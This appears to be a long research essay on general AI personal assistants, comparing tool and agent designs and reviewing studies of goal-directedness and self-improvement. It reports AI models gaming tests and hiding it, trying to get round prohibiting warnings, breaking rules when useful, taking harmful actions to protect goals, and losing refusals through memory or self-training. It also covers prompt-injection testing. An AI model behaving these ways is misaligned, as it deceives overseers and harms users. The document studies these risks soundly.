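The frozen assistant would be tiresome to use, though. Suppose a user has 30 kinds of job that recur every month, each involving one preference that the assistant can't guess, such as the heading for client lunches. An assistant that keeps corrections needs 30 in the first year, while the frozen one needs 360. Self-improvement also helps when the world changes after training ends, because an assistant that works out how to use a redesigned website can save the method. Self-improvement mainly makes a general assistant cheaper to run and better suited to one person. For a weaker model, which can't work everything out afresh, it may also determine whether the assistant is general at all.

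An assistant that needs approval for every action can still be general, as long as it works out what to do and the user only says yes or no. Many human assistants can't spend money without a signature, but that doesn't mean they lack the ability. If the user has to tell the assistant which button to press next, the user is supplying the skill. Approvals also take time. If an errand has 40 steps and each approval takes 15 seconds, the user spends ten minutes approving them, which for many errands is longer than doing it in person. Such an assistant would be general in ability but of little use, which its owner could fix by changing the permissions.

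An assistant with a credit card could appear general by passing every difficult job to a freelancer. Human assistants hire people too, and an assistant that finds a good plumber, agrees a price and checks the repair has done what the user wanted. But if the assistant paid someone to read the user's emails and decide how to answer them, the judgement that makes a human assistant general would come from the person it hired. A fair test would let an assistant hire only for jobs that a competent human assistant would also hire for, on the same budget, so an assistant that could do nothing but hire would fail.

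### What current assistants can do, may do and do reliably

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced Dots by comparing them to a chief of staff that people can delegate ambitious work to, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. CBS News names Muse and Google's Gemini Spark as competitors. Hermes Agent is a more technical alternative.

Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and can hand parts of a job to subagents, which are agents working under it. It can follow up by text message, email or Slack. OpenAI's directory lists more than 10,000 plugins for ChatGPT, including ones for restaurant bookings and groceries. Muse runs on a separate virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) for each user. It connects to services such as Google Workspace, Spotify and Apple Health, and can plan how to reach a goal and carry on with the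 work by itself.

On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, both probably belong at 3 for autonomy, because they do most things alone and ask about the critical ones. Both could arguably get a 4 for goal complexity. For efficacy, a 3 would match the grade Claude 3.5 Sonnet received for similar access, though the ability to buy things arguably justifies a 4. Hermes would get similar grades, except that its autonomy depends more on its owner's choices. All three get at least a 3 for generality, the grade ChatGPT-3.5 already had. That scale is too coarse to show what has changed since 2022, which is mostly persistence, access and the ability to pick up new skills.

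A product's abilities are also easy to confuse with its permissions, or with what it can be trusted to get right:

| | Can do | May do without asking | Evidence on reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | Use a browser, connected apps and subagents; handle recurring work | Watch, research and draft; never buy | Kept to changed permissions in 45 of 49 tests |
| Muse | Use a browser and connected apps; write software; connect itself to some new services | Low-risk tasks and whatever else the user has pre-approved; never buy | Meta expects some mistakes |
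| Hermes Agent | Run commands and scripts; write and revise its own skills | Depends on the owner's set-up | Its self-written skills vary in quality |

These assistants are deliberately allowed to do less than they can. Dots can fill in a password and complete a purchase, but the user approves every purchase, and the payment system hides the card details from the Dot. Muse also needs approval for each purchase. For other tasks, its user can give a standing permission and choose how long it lasts. Meta explains that a separate security agent checks Muse's actions against those permissions.

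Muse and Dots handle memory differently. Muse's users can see and edit what it remembers, or tell it to forget a person. According to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, a Dot's user can ask it not to use certain information but can't delete individual memories, and must delete the whole Dot to clear what it has retained. Errors are therefore harder to remove from a Dot, and they do more harm when memory persists.

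Most of the detailed evidence on reliability concerns Dots. The GPT-6 Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026) reports how well Dots, which ran on that model at launch, kept within their instructions. In one test, researchers changed the task or the permissions partway through. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which the user explicitly changed a permission. In the other four, the boundaries were somewhat ambiguous.

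In a longer test, Dots did a series of related tasks. The limits often changed without anyone saying so, and the Dots had to infer them from records and common sense. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of runs contained a moderate violation, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten tasks in between, 19.7% did. No run contained a severe violation.

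If every task carried the same independent risk q, the shorter series of seven tasks would imply

1 − (1 − q)⁷ = 0.086, so q ≈ 1.3%

and the longer series of twelve would then go wrong about 14% of the time. The observed figure is higher. Violations may become more likely as old tasks and permissions pile up, though with few runs the difference could be chance. A personal assistant would handle far more than twelve tasks in a month, so this matters more for persistence than any result from a single task. The test was harder than everyday use in one respect, since most people's permissions don't shift silently from one errand to the next.

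OpenAI also tested whether Dots would follow orders from strangers. It sent them 100 simulated batches of 500 emails, a third of them written by an AI attacker to make the Dot leak information or divert a payment. No attack succeeded, but with only 100 batches, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% per batch. Human testers did find some weaknesses, most of which took a lot of preparation to exploit. The model, GPT-6 Astra, did worse at respecting warnings. In 15% to 17% of runs, it tried to get round a warning that prohibited an action. These were mostly low-stakes situations without the safeguards of the finished product.

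All of these tests measure whether a Dot stays within bounds, which is only part of reliability. A Dot that never exceeded its permissions might still ask the wrong shop for the refund. But problems with authorisation are already holding products back, and a more capable model can be less suitable as an assistant than its predecessor. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen slightly short of the company's standard for keeping to its assigned task and permissions, CBS News reports.

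### How broad the abilities are

The Remote Labor Index is the best available measure of whether agents can do many kinds of paid work. It measures how often their work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika et al. introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

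The best score on the index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, which is strong evidence that agents have become broader as well as better at programming. The score is still below half. If the index's projects represent the work that people delegate, agents can't yet do "most" of it, though the match is only rough. Freelance projects require professional quality and booking a dentist appointment doesn't, so an assistant could fail most of the index and still handle most errands. But a freelancer also gets a written brief and the necessary files, while a personal assistant has to work out from scattered emails what its user wants and may have to deal with other people. The index doesn't test persistence or access to accounts.

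Stein studied breadth by collecting 177,436 publicly available tools for agents, published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein sorted them into tools for perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something, such as by sending an email). Action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65% over that period. The growth came mostly from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

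Agents increasingly act using tools that aren't tied to one service, but mostly in one field. Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. The remaining third comprises almost 60,000 tools in areas such as finance and administration, but people download them far less. Stein measures use by downloads from two registries that serve mainly programmers, which probably exaggerates software's share. People may also download a tool without using it, and people who use Muse or Dots never visit such a registry. The figures still suggest that agents can do a wider range of tasks than people use them for.

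AI systems also write a growing share of these tools. Stein found signs of AI help in 6% of new tool packages in January 2025 and in 62% in February 2026. A person probably still decided what to build in most cases. But an agent can now write most of the code that connects an assistant to a new service, which used to require a developer. This removes one of the main limits on what an assistant can take on.

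### One threshold or several

No single moment separates an ordinary assistant from a general one. Autonomy, access and persistence can each change without the others, sometimes because a user has ticked a box. Reliability adds further thresholds, because different errands need different amounts of it. Let S be the time that a success saves, L the time that a failure costs and c the time it takes to check the result. Delegating saves time on average if the assistant's success rate p satisfies

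p > (L + c)/(L + S)

For a restaurant booking, a success might save 10 minutes, a failure might waste 15, and checking might take one. The assistant then has to succeed more than 64% of the time to save the user time on average. For a visa application, a success might save two hours, a failure might lead to 40 hours of calls and rebooking, and checking might take 20 minutes, which raises the required success rate to about 96%. An assistant could be ready for the first errand years before the second, so a user with simple needs would find it general long before one with complicated affairs did.

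The most important of these thresholds is the point at which an assistant can work out or build what it lacks. Until then, its range grows only as fast as its developer adds new kinds of jobs. After that, its range depends on its permissions and on how often it gets unfamiliar things right. Muse and Hermes Agent have partly crossed this threshold, and Dots, which have a browser and can start programming jobs, have probably crossed it to a similar extent. Nobody has yet shown that any of them is general by the working definition, which requires completing most kinds of delegated work as reliably as a competent human assistant.

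## Whether a general assistant is a tool or an agent, and how to tell

An assistant could know enough to handle most of what a person delegates and still only give advice, leaving its user to send every email and make every booking. Writers on AI risk have argued since the early 2010s about whether such AI would be safer, and whether people would settle for it if they could have AI that acts. Assistants that act are now ordinary products, which answers the second question. It is still unclear whether a single lasting goal guides everything such an assistant does, and how anyone could find out.

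### AI that only advises

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for AI that gives advice in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with AI risk. His example, quoted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he does, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. It scores possible routes, shows the best one and lets the driver ask for another.

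Karnofsky thought that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximize some measure, given the available data. A tool then explains the result to the user, including the likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. He assumed that programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, as they can in most software, and that a program that only displays its results has no reason to mislead anyone. If both assumptions hold, even a very capable AI could run in "tool mode" and be extremely useful, yet much safer than an agent.

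Giving advice also affects the world. If a developer rewards an AI adviser for predictions that come true, the training favours gloomy forecasts, because telling someone that they will miss the tax deadline may discourage them enough that they do miss it. Complicated advice is also hard to check. Someone given a 400-step plan for reorganising a hospital will rely on the summary. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen cites a warning by Stuart Armstrong, who also writes on AI risk, that such a summary might leave out a serious drawback or describe it in the most attractive terms. People also check less as they come to trust the advice.

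In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes a partial way to keep an adviser from misleading its user. The adviser can rate each option by what would happen if the user chose it, and ignore how likely the user is to choose it, so it gains nothing by making one option sound better than it is. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons.

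### When the best advice is to use an agent

Armstrong also argued, in reply to Karnofsky, that when someone asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the money, staff and equipment available, the AI is part of that equipment, and perhaps the most capable part. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to let the AI pursue it directly. This needn't be explicit in the plan. The plan might include new software that happens to contain the AI, or lead people to consult the AI so often, and follow its advice so closely, that it effectively makes the decisions.

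A mild version of this already happens. If someone asks a chatbot for the least tedious way to handle monthly expenses, it may well answer that an assistant with access to their inbox could do the whole job. This is good advice, and the chatbot can give it without a hidden wish to act.

That is also the best objection to Armstrong's argument, which shows that a plan would work, not that the tool will try to carry it out. A person can reject the plan or ask for one that doesn't involve the AI. But refusing is easy only when the proposal is explicit. If the plan would turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, somebody has to spot this among hundreds of steps. The risk also grows with the range of plans a tool compares. Google Maps compares only routes, so it will never suggest driving the car itself, but a general adviser may compare almost any kind of plan.

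### Why agents might win anyway

Branwen makes two arguments against relying on tools. The commercial one is that people want results rather than advice, and that a person who has to approve each step slows everything down. As in AI research, the part of the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how fast the whole job can be done.

The pressure to drop human approval grows as the AI improves and works faster. Suppose a person needs one minute to approve a decision. If the AI takes ten minutes to reach it, dropping the approval makes the process 1.1 times as fast. If the AI takes one second, dropping the approval makes it 61 times as fast.

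The person's contribution can shrink, as it did in "advanced chess", where people compete with the help of programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, according to Branwen, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

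This argument assumes that speed matters and errors are tolerable. Chess programs also had a perfectly clear measure of success. For many personal errands, speed is unimportant and errors are not tolerable, since few people need a visa application completed within a second and a mistake could take weeks to correct. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

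The other argument is that agents learn better. A system that can choose which examples to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next will learn more from the same effort than one that takes whatever data it receives. A medical trial that can stop once the answer is clear often needs far fewer patients than one with a fixed number. Branwen adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can act when acting helps and refrain when it doesn't.

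The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, which developers find hard to ensure. Many of the useful choices on Branwen's list are also internal to the system. A map program, for example, could decide which roads to examine more closely without controlling a car. The argument therefore supports letting an AI direct its own computation and learning more strongly than it supports letting it spend money.

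The history of language models partly supports Branwen, but acting seems to matter most for learning how to act. Models got most of their knowledge by predicting text, without choosing what to read. However, *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as increasingly important now that models use tools over many rounds. Its training method treats each round of interaction as a step to learn from.

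### General ability without one agent

Drexler expects a growing collection of AI services, each of which does a bounded task such as translating a document. Some services develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover nearly every task people want done. He calls this "comprehensive AI services", and he rejects the assumption that a very capable AI must be a single system, whether tool or agent.

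His argument about recursive improvement is that AI research is made up of tasks. If specialised systems can do those tasks, they can speed up the development of better systems, including their own replacements, without any system having to rewrite itself. People can guide the work without taking part in its fastest steps. In his view, general intelligence is the ability to develop new capabilities, and it belongs to the whole collection of systems.

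Drexler also argues that a group of agents doesn't have to behave like one big agent. Its members can compete with and criticise one another, and their combined behaviour need not serve a single aim. He sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI. He doesn't think such a world would be safe, because bad actors could use the services or build dangerous agents with them.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed these ideas with Drexler and published his objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argues that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's view in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. He also argues that something has to choose and combine the services for each new job. This overseer would need broad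 knowledge and the ability to make and monitor long plans, so it might be the kind of agent Drexler hoped to do without. Ngo also expects companies to remove people from decisions, since there is little reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy.

As in Drexler's picture, AI companies now develop successor models by having many AI workers do assigned tasks while researchers choose the goals, rather than by having one program rewrite itself. But the workers aren't specialised. The same foundation model can write code, analyse an experiment and draft an email, which fits Ngo's prediction that services with similar needs would merge. When every service contains a general model, only instructions and permissions keep each service to its task.

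### What it would cost to stay with tools

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, estimates how much growth an economy would give up by restricting AI to tools. It compares a "Tool World", where AI makes people more productive but never replaces them, with an "Agent World", where AI can do the work of employees and researchers by itself and companies can run as many copies as their computing power allows. Both economies grow through new ideas, and the number of ideas depends on the number of researchers.

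Sytsma simulated the years from 2025 to 2045 many times with different assumptions. On average, Agent World's economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's and ended up three to four times as large. The median difference was 2.6 points, which would make it only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. A steady 3.8-point difference would only slightly more than double it, so simulations with explosive growth must have raised the average considerably. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of simulations, where agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

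The size of the gap depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can support and on how much the economy invests in computing. It also depends on things the model leaves out. Sytsma assumes that the safety problems of Agent World are already solved and that the transition costs little. To make up for the lost growth, the unmodelled benefits of Tool World, such as safety and stability, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's current GDP. That is a large sum, but people who think agents might cause a catastrophe could value those benefits that highly.

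As Sytsma acknowledges, the result follows largely from the definitions, because the human population limits research in Tool World but not in Agent World. Drexler's services fit neither world, because they could take over most research without forming a single agent and would then bring much of Agent World's growth. The study therefore estimates the cost of keeping people in every job, not the cost of avoiding one AI with its own long-term plan.

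### What the spread of agents has settled

AI companies set out to build agents in 2025. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects announcements from that year by OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI. Personal agents such as Dots and Muse followed in 2026. Branwen's commercial prediction has therefore held up well, while Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would mostly work like Google Maps has not. However, companies still have people approve actions where mistakes are expensive, including each purchase.

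Other parts of the dispute remain open. Karnofsky's main concern was safety, and the popularity of agents doesn't show that tools would have been less safe. It isn't evidence for Armstrong's argument either, because people decided to build agents without any tool proposing it. It also doesn't show that agents learn better, since a chatbot and an agent often run on the same model. Drexler could still be right that general ability doesn't require a single agent, because a product with subagents and thousands of plugins might be one agent or a collection of services.

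Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim, that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. They point out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks by returning the answers the tests checked for, and that users reported it hiding this. Nobody asked for that behaviour, so training can produce aims that the developer didn't intend. But a model that cheats to pass a test may have no aim that lasts beyond that task.

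### Two assistants that behave alike

The word "agent" doesn't help much here. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) shows that researchers already disagreed about it in 1995, when Wooldridge and Jennings described a weak notion and a stronger one. The weak notion requires autonomy, interaction with other agents, responses to the surroundings and some initiative. The stronger notion adds human-like properties such as beliefs and intentions. An assistant that follows up with a landlord without a reminder meets the weak notion regardless of its internal workings, so the dispute is about whether it has something like a lasting intention.

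Two hypothetical assistants, a planner and a router, each look after one person's affairs. The planner has a single goal, to keep those affairs in order. Every morning it lists what it could do, predicts the consequences, and takes the actions that best serve that goal. The router is a simple program with no such goal. It sorts incoming events and passes each to one of thirty separate services, which do things like file receipts, arrange appointments, and send a reminder when a message has gone unanswered for seven days. No part of the router keeps track of the person's affairs as a whole.

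In March the boiler breaks. Both assistants email the landlord, send a reminder after a week, and find the letting agency's phone number after two. Their emails are identical, but the planner sends the reminder because it predicts that this will get the boiler fixed, while the router sends it because seven days have passed.

A user can't tell a tool from an agent through ordinary use, because the same record of requests and actions fits both designs. Even if the two would act differently on one job in 1,000, a user who delegates 100 jobs a month would have a 30% chance of going a year without encountering such a job. The user also has only one of the two assistants, so they can't compare them, and an odd decision could be a mistake by either.

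A behavioural test can tell apart two assistants that act alike in everyday use if it finds an unusual situation in which they act differently. If they would act identically in every possible situation, only inspecting their workings would reveal a difference.

Memory and self-written skills narrow the gap between a tool and an agent. After a few months, the router's shared memory might contain the line "the user wants the boiler fixed before winter; keep trying". Every service that reads this line would then work towards the same lasting goal. If the router also writes a skill for reviewing all open jobs on Mondays and choosing the most urgent, it has built a simple planner, which would be Ngo's overseer even though no developer designed it.

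Meanwhile, the planner saves scripts for jobs that recur. By the end of the year, it might handle nine in ten jobs by matching the request to a stored script, much as the router does, and plan only the rest. Each assistant's original design would then be a poor guide to how it works.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging a system by the kind of explanation that best predicts its behavior. The physical stance uses physical laws and the system's make-up. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The physical stance works better for a falling stone, because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain the curve of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "it heats when the room is cold" and "it wants the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

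Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a system's behavior by attributing beliefs and goals to it, works on both assistants. "It wants the boiler fixed" predicts the emails of either one, and takes much less effort than tracing a computation through billions of weights. An engineer who has the router's list of rules may find the rules more useful, though. The stance's success therefore shows how useful it is to talk about goals, which depends partly on what the observer knows. It doesn't show whether the assistant contains a goal.

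Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. A "device" model describes a system by its responses to inputs, and an "agent" model describes it by a goal that it pursues fairly well. If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G/(G + D)

where G is the probability that the agent models assign to the observed behaviour and D is the probability that the device models assign to it.

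They tried this on a triangle moving through a simple maze with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because simple reactions would hardly ever have got it there.

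In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to a different one. It looked strongly like an agent if the agent models allowed for a change of goal, and like a device if they didn't. Assistants' users often change their minds, so an observer who assumed one fixed goal might mistake an obedient planner for a device.

The method must give the same answer for the planner and the router, because it uses only behaviour and the two behave identically. It would probably favour "device" if given a month of nothing but receipts, and "agent" if given a year of varied errands.

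### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, argue that Orseau and colleagues' method can wrongly attribute purpose to an object that produces a result by luck. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water well, but it would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way.

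Their example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It slips and ends up on the opposite side a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. Going right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left with probability 0.30. If the researchers usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left. It also changes direction if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side. These changes show that the mouse goes right because of where that leads.

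The same test can separate the two assistants. Suppose the landlord's office begins moving a repair to the bottom of its list whenever a tenant sends a reminder, and announces this by email. The planner reads the email, predicts that another reminder would delay the repair, and doesn't send one. The router's reminder service still sends one after seven days.

A better test would be whether one errand affects another. If the boiler repair used up the month's budget, the planner would put off buying a new printer, but the router's shopping service would still buy it. Kenton and colleagues' method identifies which decisions serve which objectives, so it can also count agents. It would probably find one agent in the planner and either several small ones or none in the router. In one of their examples, a learning system made up of an "actor" and a "critic" counts as two agents with different objectives,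 though a less detailed diagram of the same system shows only one.

Self-improvement can make the result depend on how long the test lasts. Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent, because it would keep switching on the heater even if the heater started to cool the room. They do count the thermostat and its designers together, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do that. Similarly, they count the process that trains a model but not, in general, the trained model with its weights frozen. A router that writes its own skills includes part of its design process. It might send harmful reminders for a month, notice that repairs are taking longer, and rewrite the rule. It would then pass a season-long test but fail a week-long one that ended before the rewrite.

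The test can also address the old worry about tools that mislead. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommendation system that learns from past clicks. If the system would choose differently were its recommendations to affect people's opinions differently, it is steering those opinions rather than affecting them by accident. By the same reasoning, an adviser whose summaries would change if its users became easier to persuade is trying to influence them, even if it takes no other action, such as sending an email.

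### Relative to what?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, doubt that any such test can give a single answer. They start from four common conditions for agency and argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying each one:

- **A boundary.** The router could be just the sorting program, or it could include the services, the memory and even the user who corrects it.
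- **Being the source of its actions.** The reminder may come from the assistant, or from the person who set the seven-day rule. The answer depends on which causes the observer includes.
- **A goal.** Any behaviour fits some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, so the observer needs a rule for which goals are meaningful.
- **Adapting.** Sending different emails to different landlords could count, or only a change in the rule for writing them.

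Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame. They argue philosophically and leave a formal definition and proof to later work. The argument is persuasive, and the router's changing score on the causal test illustrates it well, but it doesn't imply that every frame is equally useful. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. Someone deciding whether to give an assistant a bank card should probably draw the boundary around everything that can affect a payment, including the assistant's memory and skills, and watch long enough to see those change.

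| Test | What the observer needs | The planner | The router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | A reason to predict the assistant | Agent | Agent, unless the observer knows its rules |
| Orseau and colleagues' comparison | A record of behaviour | Same score as the router | Same score as the planner |
| Kenton and colleagues' causal test | The power to change what actions do, and to let the assistant find out | One agent | Several small agents or none, until it rewrites its skills |
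| Abel and colleagues' frames | A choice of boundary, causes, goals and relevant changes | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |

### What experiments on language models have found

Asking an assistant about its goals may not reveal how it will behave. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap" between what models predict and how they act. A model can do well on a written test of moral dilemmas and still behave destructively as an agent with conflicting goals. Most recent experiments therefore study what models do.

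A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by judging models relative to their own abilities. An assistant that can compare hotel prices accurately but stops after three of the twenty hotels has the ability but doesn't fully apply it to the goal. The study tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and most were not fully goal-directed in this sense.

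*Instrumental Choices* (2026) gave agents realistic tasks in which breaking a rule would help. Violations were rare, but became more common when breaking the rule was more useful or the task was impossible otherwise. These conditions mattered more than telling the agent that the stakes were high. Kenton and colleagues test for this kind of behaviour, which depends on what an action achieves. However, the study found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user's interests.

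Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied how Qwen2.5-32B weighs a goal against a harm. They gave the model a goal that it could keep only by doing something harmful, and had it rank many goals by importance and many harms by severity. The sum of the two ratings explained more than half of the variation in its choices on conflicts left out of the fitting, which looks like an agent making trade-offs.

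But the same conflict led to different behaviour depending on its presentation. Setting it in a fictional story made the model more likely to refuse. Asking it to respond by using a tool instead of writing freely made harmful actions more common, and making it discover the conflict for itself made them rarer. Jaipersaud and Creager also split the rate of harmful actions into two factors:

P(harmful action) = P(reaches a decision) × P(chooses harm, given a decision)

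A 5% rate of harmful choices could mean that the model reaches a decision in every run and chooses harm in one out of 20. It could also mean that the model reaches a decision in only a tenth of runs and chooses harm in half of those. In the simulated office, low rates were mostly due to runs that never reached a decision. A more capable model might reach one more often, so a low rate in a test like this is not very reassuring.

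Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside the model, which is the only way to distinguish two systems that always behave alike. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a grid to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. But when they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. The researchers suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

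They then trained a small network to read the model's internal activity. It reconstructed the contents of about 70% of the squares and roughly located the agent and the goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, so many of the mistakes seem to come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of purpose. The researchers could also predict the model's next five moves 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance.

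This is some evidence that the model contains a map and a short plan. It doesn't show that either one causes the model's moves, because altering the internal activity didn't reliably change them. A plan to cross a grid is also far simpler than an intention to keep someone's affairs in order.

Choosing a goal is different from pursuing a given one. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose which goals to practise. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike.

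These experiments suggest that current models pursue the goals they receive, though imperfectly and in ways that depend on the setting. None of the experiments followed an assistant for months while it built up memories and skills, a period in which it could change from a router into a planner. An owner could watch for this change by altering the effects of the assistant's actions in a test copy and by reading its files. An instruction such as "keep trying until the boiler works" is much easier to find in a memory file than in a model's weights.

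## What can go wrong when an assistant changes itself

An assistant that has saved the line "keep trying until the boiler works" is no longer quite the system its developer tested, but safety testing relies on the two being the same. For example, OpenAI measured how often Dots overstepped their permissions, and anyone who reads the results will assume they apply to the Dot on their own account. In the notation A = (θ, Σ), a test covers one pair of weights and scaffold, and self-improvement replaces that pair with a different one.

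Memories and skills weaken the assumption fastest, because an assistant may add one after every job. If it has 20 saved notes, each of which could be present or absent, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible versions of it, far too many to test. An agent that edits its own program can alter something the tests depended on. For example, if a rule in the control code halts the agent before every payment, a test that finds no unauthorised payments applies only to the model and the rule together. It doesn't show what would happen if the agent removed the rule. Retraining can change behaviour on any task, including tasks that nobody thinks to retest.

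A developer tests each successor model before release but may already be using it to build the next one. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that as generations arrive sooner, people have less time to verify that a model is safe before it starts this work.

Many changes are harmless, and some make an assistant safer, such as saving a note that its user wants to approve every payment. But experiments show that harmful changes can arise without anyone intending them.

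### Four routes to misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean harmful change in an agent's behaviour that comes from its own self-improvement. It can happen without an attacker or harmful training data. They looked for it in systems that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow (the part of the control code that sets the order in which an agent calls its model).

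**Weights.** Shao and colleagues compared how models, including those from *Absolute Zero*, responded to harmful requests before and after training on their own output. Every model was less safe after the training. They also repeated the training on two small models, testing them every ten steps, and the share of safe answers drifted down over 200 steps. Another agent, which had taught itself to operate a computer, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites (fake websites that steal passwords) before self-training. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and clicked the links.

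Several of these were base models, which have had little training to refuse harmful requests, so they are a poor guide to how finished assistants behave. But safety also declined in a version of Llama 3.1 70B that had been trained to refuse such requests. Further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals no matter who wrote the data, so retraining in general may have caused the decline.

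**Memory.** SE-Agent, a coding agent, writes down strategies from its past attempts. Shao and colleagues ran it for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, then asked it for harmful programs. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them, and the share for which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights did not change, and the strategies came from ordinary software repairs. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without considering whether it fits. Advice on solving coding problems may lead an agent to treat any request as another coding problem.

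A memory of past successes can also lead an agent to repeat what worked before, even when doing so harms the user or the business. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the feedback they received. In one case, a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breaths to someone who had been shot. Across seven models, an average of 71.8% of responses followed what had worked before at the expense of the user or the business. Without the memory, none did. The figure measures how strongly a lopsided memory can influence a model, but because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, it doesn't measure how often such memories arise.

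They also simulated a customer-service agent that built up its own history. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. So a single event can change an agent through its memory, whereas the decline from self-training was gradual.

Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks in which an agent could save a tool during the first task and reuse it in the second. For example, an agent might unpack a harmless archive file, save a tool for doing so, and then get another archive that could contain a file designed to end up outside the chosen folder. On average, the agents handled 65.5% of the follow-up tasks unsafely. In just over half of these failures the saved tool was faulty, and in the rest the tool was sound but the agent left out a necessary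 check. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest failure rate, 56%, but it also judged the results. An agent that wrote a new script each time might make many of the same mistakes, so reusing tools probably doesn't account for the whole 65.5%.

Agents can also install tools that other people wrote. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked six models to turn them into tools. The highest refusal rate was 7.3%, and GPT-4o refused one sample.

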